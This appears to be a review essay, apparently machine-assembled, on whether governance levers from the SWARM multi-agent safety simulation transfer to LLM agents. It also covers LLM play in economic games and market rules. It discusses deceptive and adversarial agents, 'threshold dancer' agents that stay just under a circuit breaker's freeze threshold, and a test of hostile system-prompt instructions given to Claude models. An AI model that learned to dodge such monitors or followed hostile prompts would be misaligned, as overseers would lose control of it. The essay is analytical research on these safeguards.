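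The two simulations nevertheless support opposite policies. Taken alone, the table implies that harm charges are ruinous and do nothing for safety, while the Mesa result supports using them. Neither simulation used an LLM, so a change to the scripted model was enough to reverse the advice. Any test of whether the effect of a harm charge transfers to LLM agents must therefore specify which of the two scripted effects it means. The adaptive version is probably the better guide because an LLM agent can turn down an offer, but this is a guess about LLM behaviour that neither simulation tested.

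### Taxes, audits, reputation and circuit breakers

Aiersilan and Savitt varied four other levers, again with five runs per setting. Judging by the matching figures, they started each time from their "strict governance" scenario, which has three honest agents, two opportunists, one deceptive agent and one adversarial agent.

| Lever | Settings | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on interactions | 0 → 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136.2 → 72.4 |
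| Chance of an audit | 0 → 50% | 0.299 → 0.300 | 111.9 → 106.7 |
| Reputation kept each period | 100% → 70% | 0.292 → 0.303 | 117.7 → 108.2 |
| Circuit breaker threshold | 0.80 → 0.35 → 0.20 | 0.327 → 0.300 → 0.335 | 147.0 → 108.5 → 38.2 |

Audits barely changed toxicity even when they covered half of all interactions. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties are too small. The limitations they list suggest a simpler explanation, that agents with fixed scripts can't be deterred. Making the penalty ten times larger would lower the payoffs of the agents it caught but wouldn't change their behavior.

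Unlike with ρ, welfare didn't fall in a straight line as the tax rose. The first 5 percentage points lowered welfare by 15.1 units, while the step from 20 to 30 per cent lowered it by only 18.4, or about 9 units for every 5 points. A pure bookkeeping effect would be linear, so something in the simulation does respond to the tax, though Aiersilan and Savitt don't identify it. They call the tax a "pure deadweight loss", the economists' term for value that nobody receives. But the payoff formulas subtract the tax without crediting the revenue to anyone, so some of this loss may be uncounted revenue.

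Reputation also directly affects payoffs, so making it fade lowers welfare almost by definition. Toxicity rose from 0.292 to 0.303 when reputation faded, an increase not much larger than the variation between runs.

The circuit breaker instead freezes an agent for a while if its recent toxicity exceeds a threshold or it commits too many violations. This can lower average toxicity without changing any agent's behaviour, because it removes the worst agents from the average. Suppose five agents are equally active, four with a toxicity of 0.25 and one with 0.90. Freezing the fifth lowers the average from 0.38 to 0.25, although the other four behave as before.

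A breaker can also be too sensitive. The honest agents' average p of 0.742 corresponds to a toxicity of about 0.26, which is above the lowest threshold of 0.20. At that setting the breaker probably froze honest agents too, which would explain why welfare dropped to 38.2 and toxicity went up. Toxicity was lowest at a threshold of 0.35, which is above a typical honest agent's toxicity.

The breaker's effect seems more likely to transfer than that of a fine or an audit, because the breaker works by removing agents. But its effect depends on how much agents differ. LLM agents often vary less than the populations they replace, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found in a comparison with people. If every agent in a group had a toxicity near 0.25, a threshold of 0.35 would freeze none of them and a threshold of 0.20 would freeze them all. The best threshold for a varied group of scripted agents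 could therefore be useless for a uniform group of LLM agents.

Agents might also learn to stay under the threshold. The threshold dancers do this by design. Of the seven scenarios, the one with three threshold dancers had the highest welfare, at 354.8, and a toxicity of 0.353. Aiersilan and Savitt present this as agents operating just below a freeze threshold of about 0.35. But according to their settings, the breaker in that scenario had a threshold of 0.80, so most of these agents may never have come near it.

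The paper's main result about governance needs even more caution. Aiersilan and Savitt report that strict governance cut welfare by 40 per cent, from 181.4 to 108.5, and left toxicity unchanged at 0.300. But the scenarios they compare differ in more than governance. The ungoverned baseline has three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceptive agent. The strict scenario has an extra opportunist and an adversarial agent, and uses different values for s⁺, s⁻ and h. The governance levers may therefore have achieved nothing, or they may have kept a more dangerous population as safe as a milder one. To find out, someone would have to rerun the strict scenario with the same population and payoffs but every lever switched off.

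### The tests with LLM agents

The companion experiments used LLMs from 2024, which are far behind current ones. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, controlled characters in Concordia, a framework for simulating LLM agents in social settings. The LLM agents made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents. The LLM agents' average payoff was 0.544, compared with 0.551 for the scripted agents, and their average p was 0.752.

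SWARM calculates payoffs from p, so two groups with similar values of p will tend to have similar payoffs. The similarity in payoffs that Aiersilan and Savitt emphasise therefore adds little to the similarity in p. The similarity in p is itself hard to interpret, because a p of 0.752 is close to the average for honest scripts but also only slightly below the 0.77 of the deceptive agent that achieves nothing.

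The difference in activity may matter more for governance. A levy on each interaction raises eight times as much from agents that interact eight times as often. The slope of the line in the ρ experiment also depends on the number of interactions, as well as their average toxicity. With eight times as many interactions of the same quality, welfare would fall by more than 2,600 between ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, instead of by 330. A breaker that counts violations would also trip sooner, even if the agents were no more likely to commit one per interaction. So even a purely direct effect could have a very different size for these LLM agents.

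GPT-4o Mini, a small model from OpenAI, went to the other extreme and rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market that included deceptive traders. Aiersilan and Savitt think this fits the theory of adverse selection, which predicts that buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones become wary of the whole market, and trade can dry up. They may be right, but an LLM that refuses almost every trade with anyone would have produced the same figure. Running the same market with only honest traders would separate the two explanations, because deception could not be the reason for the refusals if they stayed near 73.

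The largest experiment ran 54 episodes with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested whether the agents would behave worse when the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, contained hostile instructions. None of 19 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. Aiersilan and Savitt take this as evidence that the models' safety training withstood the hostile instructions.

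A non-significant result means that the data did not rule out a difference of zero, but they may not have ruled out a large difference either. Correcting for multiple tests makes real differences even harder to detect. Researchers who run 19 tests at the usual 5 per cent level can expect about one false positive even if there are no real differences. The correction that Aiersilan and Savitt used therefore requires the strongest of the 19 results to pass a level of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, before any of them counts as significant.

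Suppose a comparison split the 54 episodes evenly between hostile and normal instructions, and the hostile instructions really did worsen behaviour by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. At that stricter level, the test would miss the effect about nine times in ten. To show that two conditions are practically the same, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would call negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that tight budgets kept their samples small and limited what the tests could detect.

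These tests also compared Claude with itself under a different prompt. Perfect agreement would have shown that the change of prompt made no difference, but not whether Claude behaves like a scripted agent.

In the Claude experiment, agents instructed to prioritise safety scored slightly worse on toxicity than the others. Aiersilan and Savitt explain that these agents used cautious, watchful language, which the scoring program counted as a lack of cooperation. This raises doubts about the measuring method. Scripted agents don't have this problem, because the simulation draws their signals directly as numbers. An LLM agent produces text, which has to be converted into signals before SWARM can calculate p. The formula for p is the same for both kinds of agent, but its inputs are measured differently.

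### Did any test change a lever for LLM agents?

None of the three LLM experiments tested a governance lever, as far as Aiersilan and Savitt describe them. They tested how active the agents were, whether hostile prompts changed them and whether they were willing to trade. The table summarising these experiments does include a 15 per cent tax, which reduced welfare from 165.1 to 140.0 and left toxicity between 0.31 and 0.34. But it's unclear from the entry what kind of agent paid the tax, because the same table includes simulations without LLMs, such as the one in Mesa.

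SWARM's package page lists the levers and includes LLM agents among several agent types, but it reports no results that combine them. In the code documentation from SWARM AI Safety, the example programs that compare lever settings use scripted agents and run without an API key, the password that a program needs to use a commercial LLM. The LLM demonstration is a separate program that does need a key. A user could presumably combine the two.

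The findings page comes closest to an exception. According to one entry, based on 210 runs, a forced cooperation window of three turns eliminated escalation. Another, based on 120 runs, links transparency and safety training to a fall in the rate of nuclear use from 60 to 30 per cent. A neighbouring entry mentions temperature, a setting that controls randomness in LLMs, so these experiments may well have used LLM agents too. A cooperation window is certainly a lever, but the page doesn't identify the agents or give results for scripted agents under the same rule, so the two kinds of agent can't be compared.

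SWARM shows that its measuring method runs on LLM agents, though there is some doubt about how it scores their language. The average payoff was similar for scripted and LLM agents in one experiment, but the number of proposals differed by a factor of eight. The experiments did not test whether the levers' effects, their ranking or the mechanisms behind them transfer to LLM agents.

Aiersilan and Savitt are more careful elsewhere in the paper. In the abstract, they say that the governance layer "can be applied" to LLM agents without changes to its architecture, a claim about software that their tests support. In the limits section, they write only that the tests "suggest transferability". According to the code documentation, governance mechanisms calibrated for one population can fail in a mixed one, and a more capable agent might easily evade a breaker that catches a weaker agent.

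The missing experiment could be small. A researcher could run the Concordia agents several times at ρ = 0, record their interactions, and use them to calculate the line that welfare would follow if no agent reacted. Further runs at ρ = 1 would show how far the agents depart from that line. The researcher would also have to decide how to describe the charge to the agents, which wasn't necessary with the scripts because they ignore the charge.

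## How does language model play in economic games depart from the rational agent?

SWARM's scripted agents ignored what they were charged, whereas many economics simulations give every agent a formula that picks whichever option pays it most. A rational agent like this responds to a fine or reward as soon as the amount is large enough to change which option pays most, so a researcher can often work out its effect on paper. Researchers can use economic games to measure how closely LLM agents follow the same formula, because theory gives an exact prediction of what a rational agent would do.

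### What the rational agent assumes

A rational agent has stable preferences over payoffs, so it ranks the same outcomes the same way every time. It plays a best response, the action that gives it the highest payoff given what it expects the other players to do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. If a rational agent knows when a game will end, it uses backward induction, working out the last round first and then each earlier one. Wording doesn't affect its choices, so it acts the same way in a story about prisoners as in one about fishing if the payoffs are the same.

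The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what follows from these assumptions. The version below comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other player defects. In a single round, a rational player who wants only points for itself therefore defects whatever it expects the other player to do. Two such players get 5 points each, although they could have had 8 each by cooperating.

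Playing ten rounds doesn't lead to cooperation if both players know there will be ten. Nothing comes after round 10, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in round 10 regardless, neither can use it to reward cooperation in round 9, so they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both finish with 50 points instead of the 80 they would get by always cooperating.

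Backward induction fails when nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 8/(1−d) points on average, while defecting straight away earns 10 + 5d/(1−d), so cooperation is a best response if d is at least 0.4.

Given the payoffs in the table, a fine on defection of more than 2 points makes cooperation the best response to a cooperator in a single round, but only a fine of more than 5 makes it the best response to a defector. Rational agents would therefore still defect with a fine of 1 point and all cooperate with a fine of 6. With a fine of 4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other.

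A rational agent can be unselfish. A modeller can have it value each point the other player gets as much as w points of its own. Suppose each player gets 8 points when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, the agent will cooperate with a cooperator if 8 + 8w is at least 10, which means w is at least 0.25. But the modeller can use w to predict the effect of a new fine only if w stays the same from one situation to the next.

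### GPT-4's grudges and stubbornness

Akata and colleagues had five LLMs, all from 2023 or earlier, play 1,224 games of ten rounds against each other. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also added simple scripted opponents. Two copies of GPT-4, the strongest of the models, cooperated in all ten rounds, although the prompt stated the number of rounds. GPT-4 also cooperated throughout with a script that always cooperates, earning 80 points when it could have earned 100 by defecting.

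Another script defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that one defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 earned 90 points this way and would have earned 72 by cooperating in the last nine rounds. But a fixed w can't explain how it treated both scripts. In the last round, when its choice could not affect later play, cooperating with the first script implies a w of at least 0.25. Defecting against the second implies a lower w, assuming GPT-4 expected that script to cooperate again, as it had in the previous eight rounds. GPT-4's preferences seem to have depended on the history of the game as well as on the points.

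Akata and colleagues also changed GPT-4's behaviour by mentioning in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 then began to cooperate again after a defection. A selfish rational agent would have kept defecting, because the number of rounds was still known and the payoffs were the same.

GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game, the Battle of the Sexes. Two players earn 10 and 7 points if both choose football, 7 and 10 if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. People often settle into alternating between the two. When GPT-4 played against a script that alternated, it chose its favourite in every round, so the two matched half the time and GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating too.

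GPT-4 failed to play a best response even though it could predict the other player's moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the script's next move, it predicted the pattern correctly from round 5. When the prompt asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began taking turns from round 5. Asking for a prediction first also improved its coordination with people in an experiment with 195 participants.

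### Reasoning makes models less generous

Many newer LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models with and without this step in five model families. In its public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a pool, which is doubled and shared equally. Each contribution therefore loses the contributor 50 points but gains the group 100.

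Other games tested whether a model would give up some of its own points to take points away from someone, either a partner who had given nothing in return for a gift or, in another game, a stranger who had taken points from a third player. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed or punished, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model family | Contributed | Punished partner | Punished stranger |
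|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 → 93 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64 → 0 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Contributions fell in every family, though only slightly for Claude. The models in each pair may differ in ways other than reasoning, but Li and Shirado also tested reasoning within a single model. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, and in 33 per cent when it was prompted to write 15 steps of reasoning first.

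The results on punishment are less clear. Reasoning models punished partners less in all five families, but punished strangers less in only three. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude demanded larger offers. Li and Shirado's abstract overstates these results by describing a consistent fall in the enforcement of norms.

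DeepSeek-R1 is the oddest case. In the public goods game it never contributed to the pool, which is what a selfish rational agent would do in a single round, but in the punishment game it paid to punish the stranger every time, which such an agent wouldn't do. The prompts didn't say whether there would be more rounds, so both contributing and punishing could have been ways to gain later. Even then, it's hard to see why R1 would always punish but never contribute. A simulation that estimated R1's selfishness from the public goods game would wrongly predict that it wouldn't punish.

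One classic result from scripted models of public goods did carry over to language model agents. In the scripted models, free riders usually earn more than the contributors in their group, but groups with more free riders earn less. Li and Shirado found the same pattern when they mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. The o1 agents tended to earn more than the GPT-4o agents in their group, but all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. This pattern follows from the payoffs once some agents contribute and others don't, so it may transfer even when a theory of who contributes does not.

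### Shortening the game

Changing how often the same agents meet again is one possible way to govern them, because a market's rules can favour long relationships or one-off deals. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this in a series of Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. The main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten scripted strategies and two LLMs. Each ran for five phases. In each phase, everyone played everyone else, and the strategies with the best scores received more copies in the next phase.

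Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros set the chance that a match would end after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so the threat can sustain cooperation at 10 and 25 per cent but not at 75.

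| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o Mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed at the setting where theory predicts it should. GPT-4o Mini's cooperation did not collapse there, and its two copies died out after two phases, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16.

GPT-4o Mini's rise to 96 per cent cooperation may be due to short matches rather than greater trust. When three matches in four end after one round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, so a player that always opens by cooperating will have a high cooperation rate without changing its strategy. But Gemini's fall to 2 per cent must reflect a different way of playing. Each tournament ran only once, so the final numbers of copies are less reliable than the gap between 2 and 96 per cent.

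The predicted effect of shorter relationships therefore transferred to one LLM but not to another with the same prompt. Both were small models from 2024 and 2025. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, reports that LLMs matched and sometimes beat the best of 240 scripted strategies in a similar tournament. That is a good sign of ability, but predicting the effect of shorter relationships still requires knowing which LLM the agents use.

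### Newer models

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether LLMs are steadily becoming more rational, a trend that would make the older results matter less each year. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

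Cooperation also changed in opposite directions across the two developers' newer models. It fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. A simulation that matched an agent running on one model could therefore be badly wrong after an upgrade.

Some of Affonso's other comparisons are less secure, because the models didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other as well as scripts, while the nine frontier models played only scripts and completed one trial per matchup. This matters a lot for a model that copies its opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate about 72 per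 cent of the time against opponents that cooperate in 76 per cent of rounds, but only 40 per cent of the time against opponents that cooperate in 40 per cent. The lower figure is about the rate Affonso reports for the cheaper Claude Haiku models.

The gap between Haiku and Opus may therefore come partly from their opponents. Opponents' behaviour can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. The trends for OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models are also more reliable, since those models were all tested under the same design.

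Last-round behaviour has changed since GPT-4, which Akata and colleagues say did not adjust its play at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10, when people usually do so only 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

Backward induction predicts that two rational players would defect from the start. Gemini's behaviour departs from that prediction, but it is the best response to tit for tat, one of the scripts it faced. With payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, defecting only in round 10 earns 32 points against tit for tat, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. Gemini may therefore have been playing well against its actual opponents.

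Coordination has improved too, at least for the best models. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in seven types of game, scored on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and Battle of the Sexes. Most of the open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in many of the games.

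A score above 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still a departure from rational play, although it leaves both players better off. Two of GPT-4's weaknesses, poor coordination and failure to respond to the end of a game, are smaller in some newer models. Cooperation where theory predicts defection has persisted in Claude, nearly vanished from OpenAI's smallest models and grown in Google's.

### Payoffs or the description of them?

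An LLM agent could depart from theory because it weighs the payoffs differently from a selfish player, or because it responds mainly to how the prompt describes the game. Which reason applies matters for governance, since most of the available tools change the payoffs.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found signs of the second explanation in Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. The agents' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the size of the model. The agents contributed more when the prompt described the game as open-ended than when it gave a fixed length, but they didn't contribute less when told that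 the current round was the last. Teo suggests that they recognised a type of game and adopted a level of cooperation to match, without working through the rounds.

Akata and colleagues ran a cleaner test of framing, changing the story but not the payoffs or the order of play. They told GPT-4 that it was either in a cooking competition or working on a joint project. It still kept defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma once the other player had defected, and it still failed to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. Renaming the options and counting in dollars or coins instead of points also made little difference, apart from two versions with coins. This evidence suggests that GPT-4's departures from rational play were fairly robust to wording.

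The two results are compatible. GPT-4 already almost never forgave and always chose its favourite option, so the effect of a new story would have been noticeable only if it was large. The stories also didn't describe what kind of person GPT-4 was supposed to be.

### When a persona competes with the payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) gave four LLM agents the identities of an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each agent made one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, the government could regulate or not, the activist could campaign or not, and the citizen could buy cheap or green products.

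Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote 53 scenarios, each with a story and payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. In 41 of them, such as one with a heavy carbon tax, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four players to choose green. In the other 12, such as a trade embargo that makes clean production impossible, the equilibrium is for all four to make the opposite choice, which the paper calls the Tragedy of the Commons.

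In half the conditions, each agent received a persona. The industrialist was told that it ran a large manufacturer and preferred "profitability and flexibility", but that repeated scandals could bring harsh regulation. In the other half, agents were just numbered players in a strategic game. Separately, the prompt either showed the payoff table or left the agents to infer the payoffs from the story. The study used four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and ran every combination five times, for 205 runs per condition in the green scenarios and 60 in the tragedy scenarios.

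Groups of agents with personas almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the personas without showing the payoffs didn't make them reach it more often. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a Nash equilibrium when agents had no persona.

| Model | Tragedy, payoffs visible | Green, payoffs hidden | Green, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|
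| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs. But according to the appendix, agents without a persona were also told to reason about best responses and Nash equilibria, and to find the equilibrium directly when they could see the payoffs. That instruction may explain some of the larger Qwen model's jump from about zero to 90 per cent. A fairer comparison would give the same instruction to agents with personas.

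The green scenarios also raise doubts about how well any of these agents followed the payoffs. An agent that follows them should find a green equilibrium as readily as a tragic one, but the larger Qwen model fell from 96.1 to 16.6 per cent in the green scenarios when it could see the payoff table. It may have misread the table's 64 numbers, or taken the talk of strategy as a cue to be selfish. Either way, its 90 per cent in the tragedy scenarios is weak evidence that it was maximising its payoff.

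Agents with personas still responded to the situation to some extent. A group reaches the tragedy equilibrium only if all four agents make the right choice at once, so a single stubborn activist can prevent it. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that agents with personas made the green choice between 20 and 59 per cent of the time in the tragedy scenarios. They must have made it far more often in the green scenarios, because whole groups usually reached the green equilibrium. The payoffs or the story could have caused this difference, since both changed together.

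Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the personas while keeping the payoffs fixed. A typical scenario produced two or more outcomes across the seven, and some produced five. One version told agents to put their numerical payoff first, which is more than a change of wording. Another only swapped the role names for near-synonyms, such as "Business Leader" for "Industrialist". They rule out chance as the cause of the differences, but the statistical test they cite compares the four models. To separate the effect of wording from chance, they would need to compare seven wordings with seven repeats of the same wording.

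Other research supports a framing effect, though. Manoranjan and Gaikwad cite a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari in which LLMs' decisions depended more on the context around a game than on its structure.

### Why a fine might not work on a persona

In a debt crisis, one of the tragedy scenarios, a regulator would face an industrialist who earns more by polluting whatever the others do. The gain from polluting is smallest, at 6.5 points, when the other three all make the green choice (9.5 points against 3 for clean production), and largest, at 15.5 points, when none of them does (15 against −0.5).

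A fine on pollution below 6.5 points would not change a rational industrialist's behavior, and a fine above 15.5 points would always lead it to produce cleanly. Between those thresholds, its choice would depend on what it expected the others to do. A scripted simulation could easily find the thresholds, and could also compare the fine with a subsidy for clean production that closes the same gap.

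If the persona decides the action, an industrialist whose persona is responsible will produce cleanly even without a fine, and one whose persona is a ruthless executive will keep polluting and pay the fine. In both cases, a fine of any size does not change behaviour, just as it did not for SWARM's scripted agents.

As with the LLM boats in the fishery example, the word "fine" might also deter an agent whatever the amount. The effect could then disappear if the agents saw only a lower balance in their accounts.

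None of these studies changed the size of a fine while keeping the persona and story the same, so it's uncertain how often this happens. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's models were also small and fairly old, and a stronger model may be better at weighing its role against its payoffs. But personas are a normal part of LLM simulations, and many commercial agents also have one, in a system prompt that describes the company they represent.

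### Closer to theory than people are

Some LLM agents fit the rational model better than people do. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but people typically choose about 37. Teo cites a 2025 study in which frontier models chose about 18.

A player can be closer to equilibrium and still not play well. If a large crowd averages 37, the best choice is about 25, so 18 is too low. A simulation with perfectly rational agents would still describe a group of such LLMs better than a group of people, at least in this game.

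The same is true of some models in social dilemmas. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B never cooperated in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game. Tran and Yu (2026) found in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that GPT-5.5 with reasoning traded almost exactly at the Nash equilibrium in a simulated market. In a separate pricing game, however, some weaker models changed their prices relative to the equilibrium when only the currency unit changed.

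Other LLMs behave more like people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour without personas, and *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found several early models more cooperative than people. LLMs therefore vary too much for a single "LLM agent" that is always kinder or always less consistent to replace the rational agent. The rational-agent assumptions may be a good first guess for a selfish reasoning model with no persona and clear payoffs. The table shows which kinds of simulation result are most at risk when those assumptions don't hold.

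| Assumption | Departure in LLM play | Simulation result at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences over payoffs | DeepSeek-R1 never contributed but always paid to punish a stranger. OpenAI's small models went from cooperating half the time to almost never. | Levels of cooperation, and forecasts for a new rule or model version based on behaviour under an old one |
| Best response | GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite with a partner that took turns. Some newer models coordinate much better. | Whether agents settle on a shared convention, and how quickly |
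| Backward induction | Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round. Qwen 2.5 agents ignored the announcement of a last round. | The effect of deadlines, contract lengths and repeat business |
| Indifference to wording | Groups with personas almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, though their instructions differed too. | The size of fine or subsidy needed, and the ranking of levers that change payoffs |

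## Do market and matching rules work whoever takes part?

LLM agents deviate from rational play in different ways, and these can change with the next version of a model. Market designers would therefore want rules that produce good outcomes even when participants choose badly. Some of the best evidence that such rules exist comes from simulated traders that picked their prices at random.

### Traders that bid at random

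In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks. In the continuous version, which most large stock exchanges use, a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an ask. Economists study these auctions in induced-value markets, where the experimenter gives each buyer a private value for one unit of an imaginary good and each seller a private cost. A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, whatever the price. A market's efficiency is the share of the maximum possible surplus that its traders achieve. The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that people in such markets soon traded near the competitive price, at which supply equals demand, although nobody had told them what it was.

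In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much of this success was due to the traders' intelligence. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) explains that they used five schedules of values and costs, and tested each with people and with two kinds of "zero-intelligence" trader. One kind chose prices at random. The other chose at random only from prices that would not cause it a loss, so a buyer bid anything from zero up to its value and a seller asked for anything from its cost upwards. These budget-limited traders had no memory and did not seek profit, yet their markets came close to 100 per cent efficiency. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency comes mostly from the rules of the market.

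Random bidding can succeed when traders get repeated tries. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100, a seller's cost is 30, and nobody asks for more than 100. The buyer's random bid will match or exceed the seller's random ask 35 per cent of the time, so the two have a 99 per cent chance of trading within ten tries. If the buyer's value is only 50, the chance on each try falls to 6 per cent. The traders with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, and a bad price does little harm because the trader can soon name another.

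The result relies on those repeated tries. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated it and found that it depends crucially on whether traders make fresh offers after each trade, a detail of the protocol that had gone unnoticed.

The best-known objection concerns prices. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be well away from the competitive price when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and five buyers each have a value of 100. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50, because half of them will sell nothing. Random sellers never ask for less than 50 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price stays above 50. Every trade still creates the full surplus of 50, so the market can be perfectly efficient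 even when its average price is above the competitive price.

Cliff and Bruten proposed "zero-intelligence-plus" traders, which also bid partly at random but learn a little from what happens in the market. According to *Time Matters* (2021), groups of them behaved like people in all of Smith's original markets. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) makes a narrower claim than the 1993 result might suggest, writing that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

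### One market under five rules

If outcomes depend mostly on the rules, changing the rules should change the outcomes even when the traders are LLM agents. Chupilkin (2026) tested this in *Artificial Institutions* with four buyers, who had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, who had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade one unit per period. Three trades give the largest possible surplus, 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. A fourth trade would reduce it by 35, because the last buyer's value is 50 and the last seller's cost is 85. The competitive price is between 65 and 70, where three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell.

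Agents knew their own value or cost and what had happened in earlier periods. The program lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any ask below the seller's cost, so the LLM agents had the same budget limit as Gode and Sunder's random traders. Only the rule of exchange changed:

- **Call market:** everyone submits one sealed price, and the program pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks for as long as they overlap.
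- **Continuous double auction:** agents arrive one at a time in random order, and each can accept the best standing offer, post an offer or pass.
- **Posted offer:** sellers post take-it-or-leave-it prices, and each buyer chooses one seller or passes.
- **Posted bid:** buyers post the prices and sellers choose.
- **Bilateral bargaining:** the program pairs buyers with sellers at random, both name one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

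The table gives the efficiency of each rule over ten markets of five periods per model. All four models date from 2025.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Posted offer | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
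| Posted bid | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

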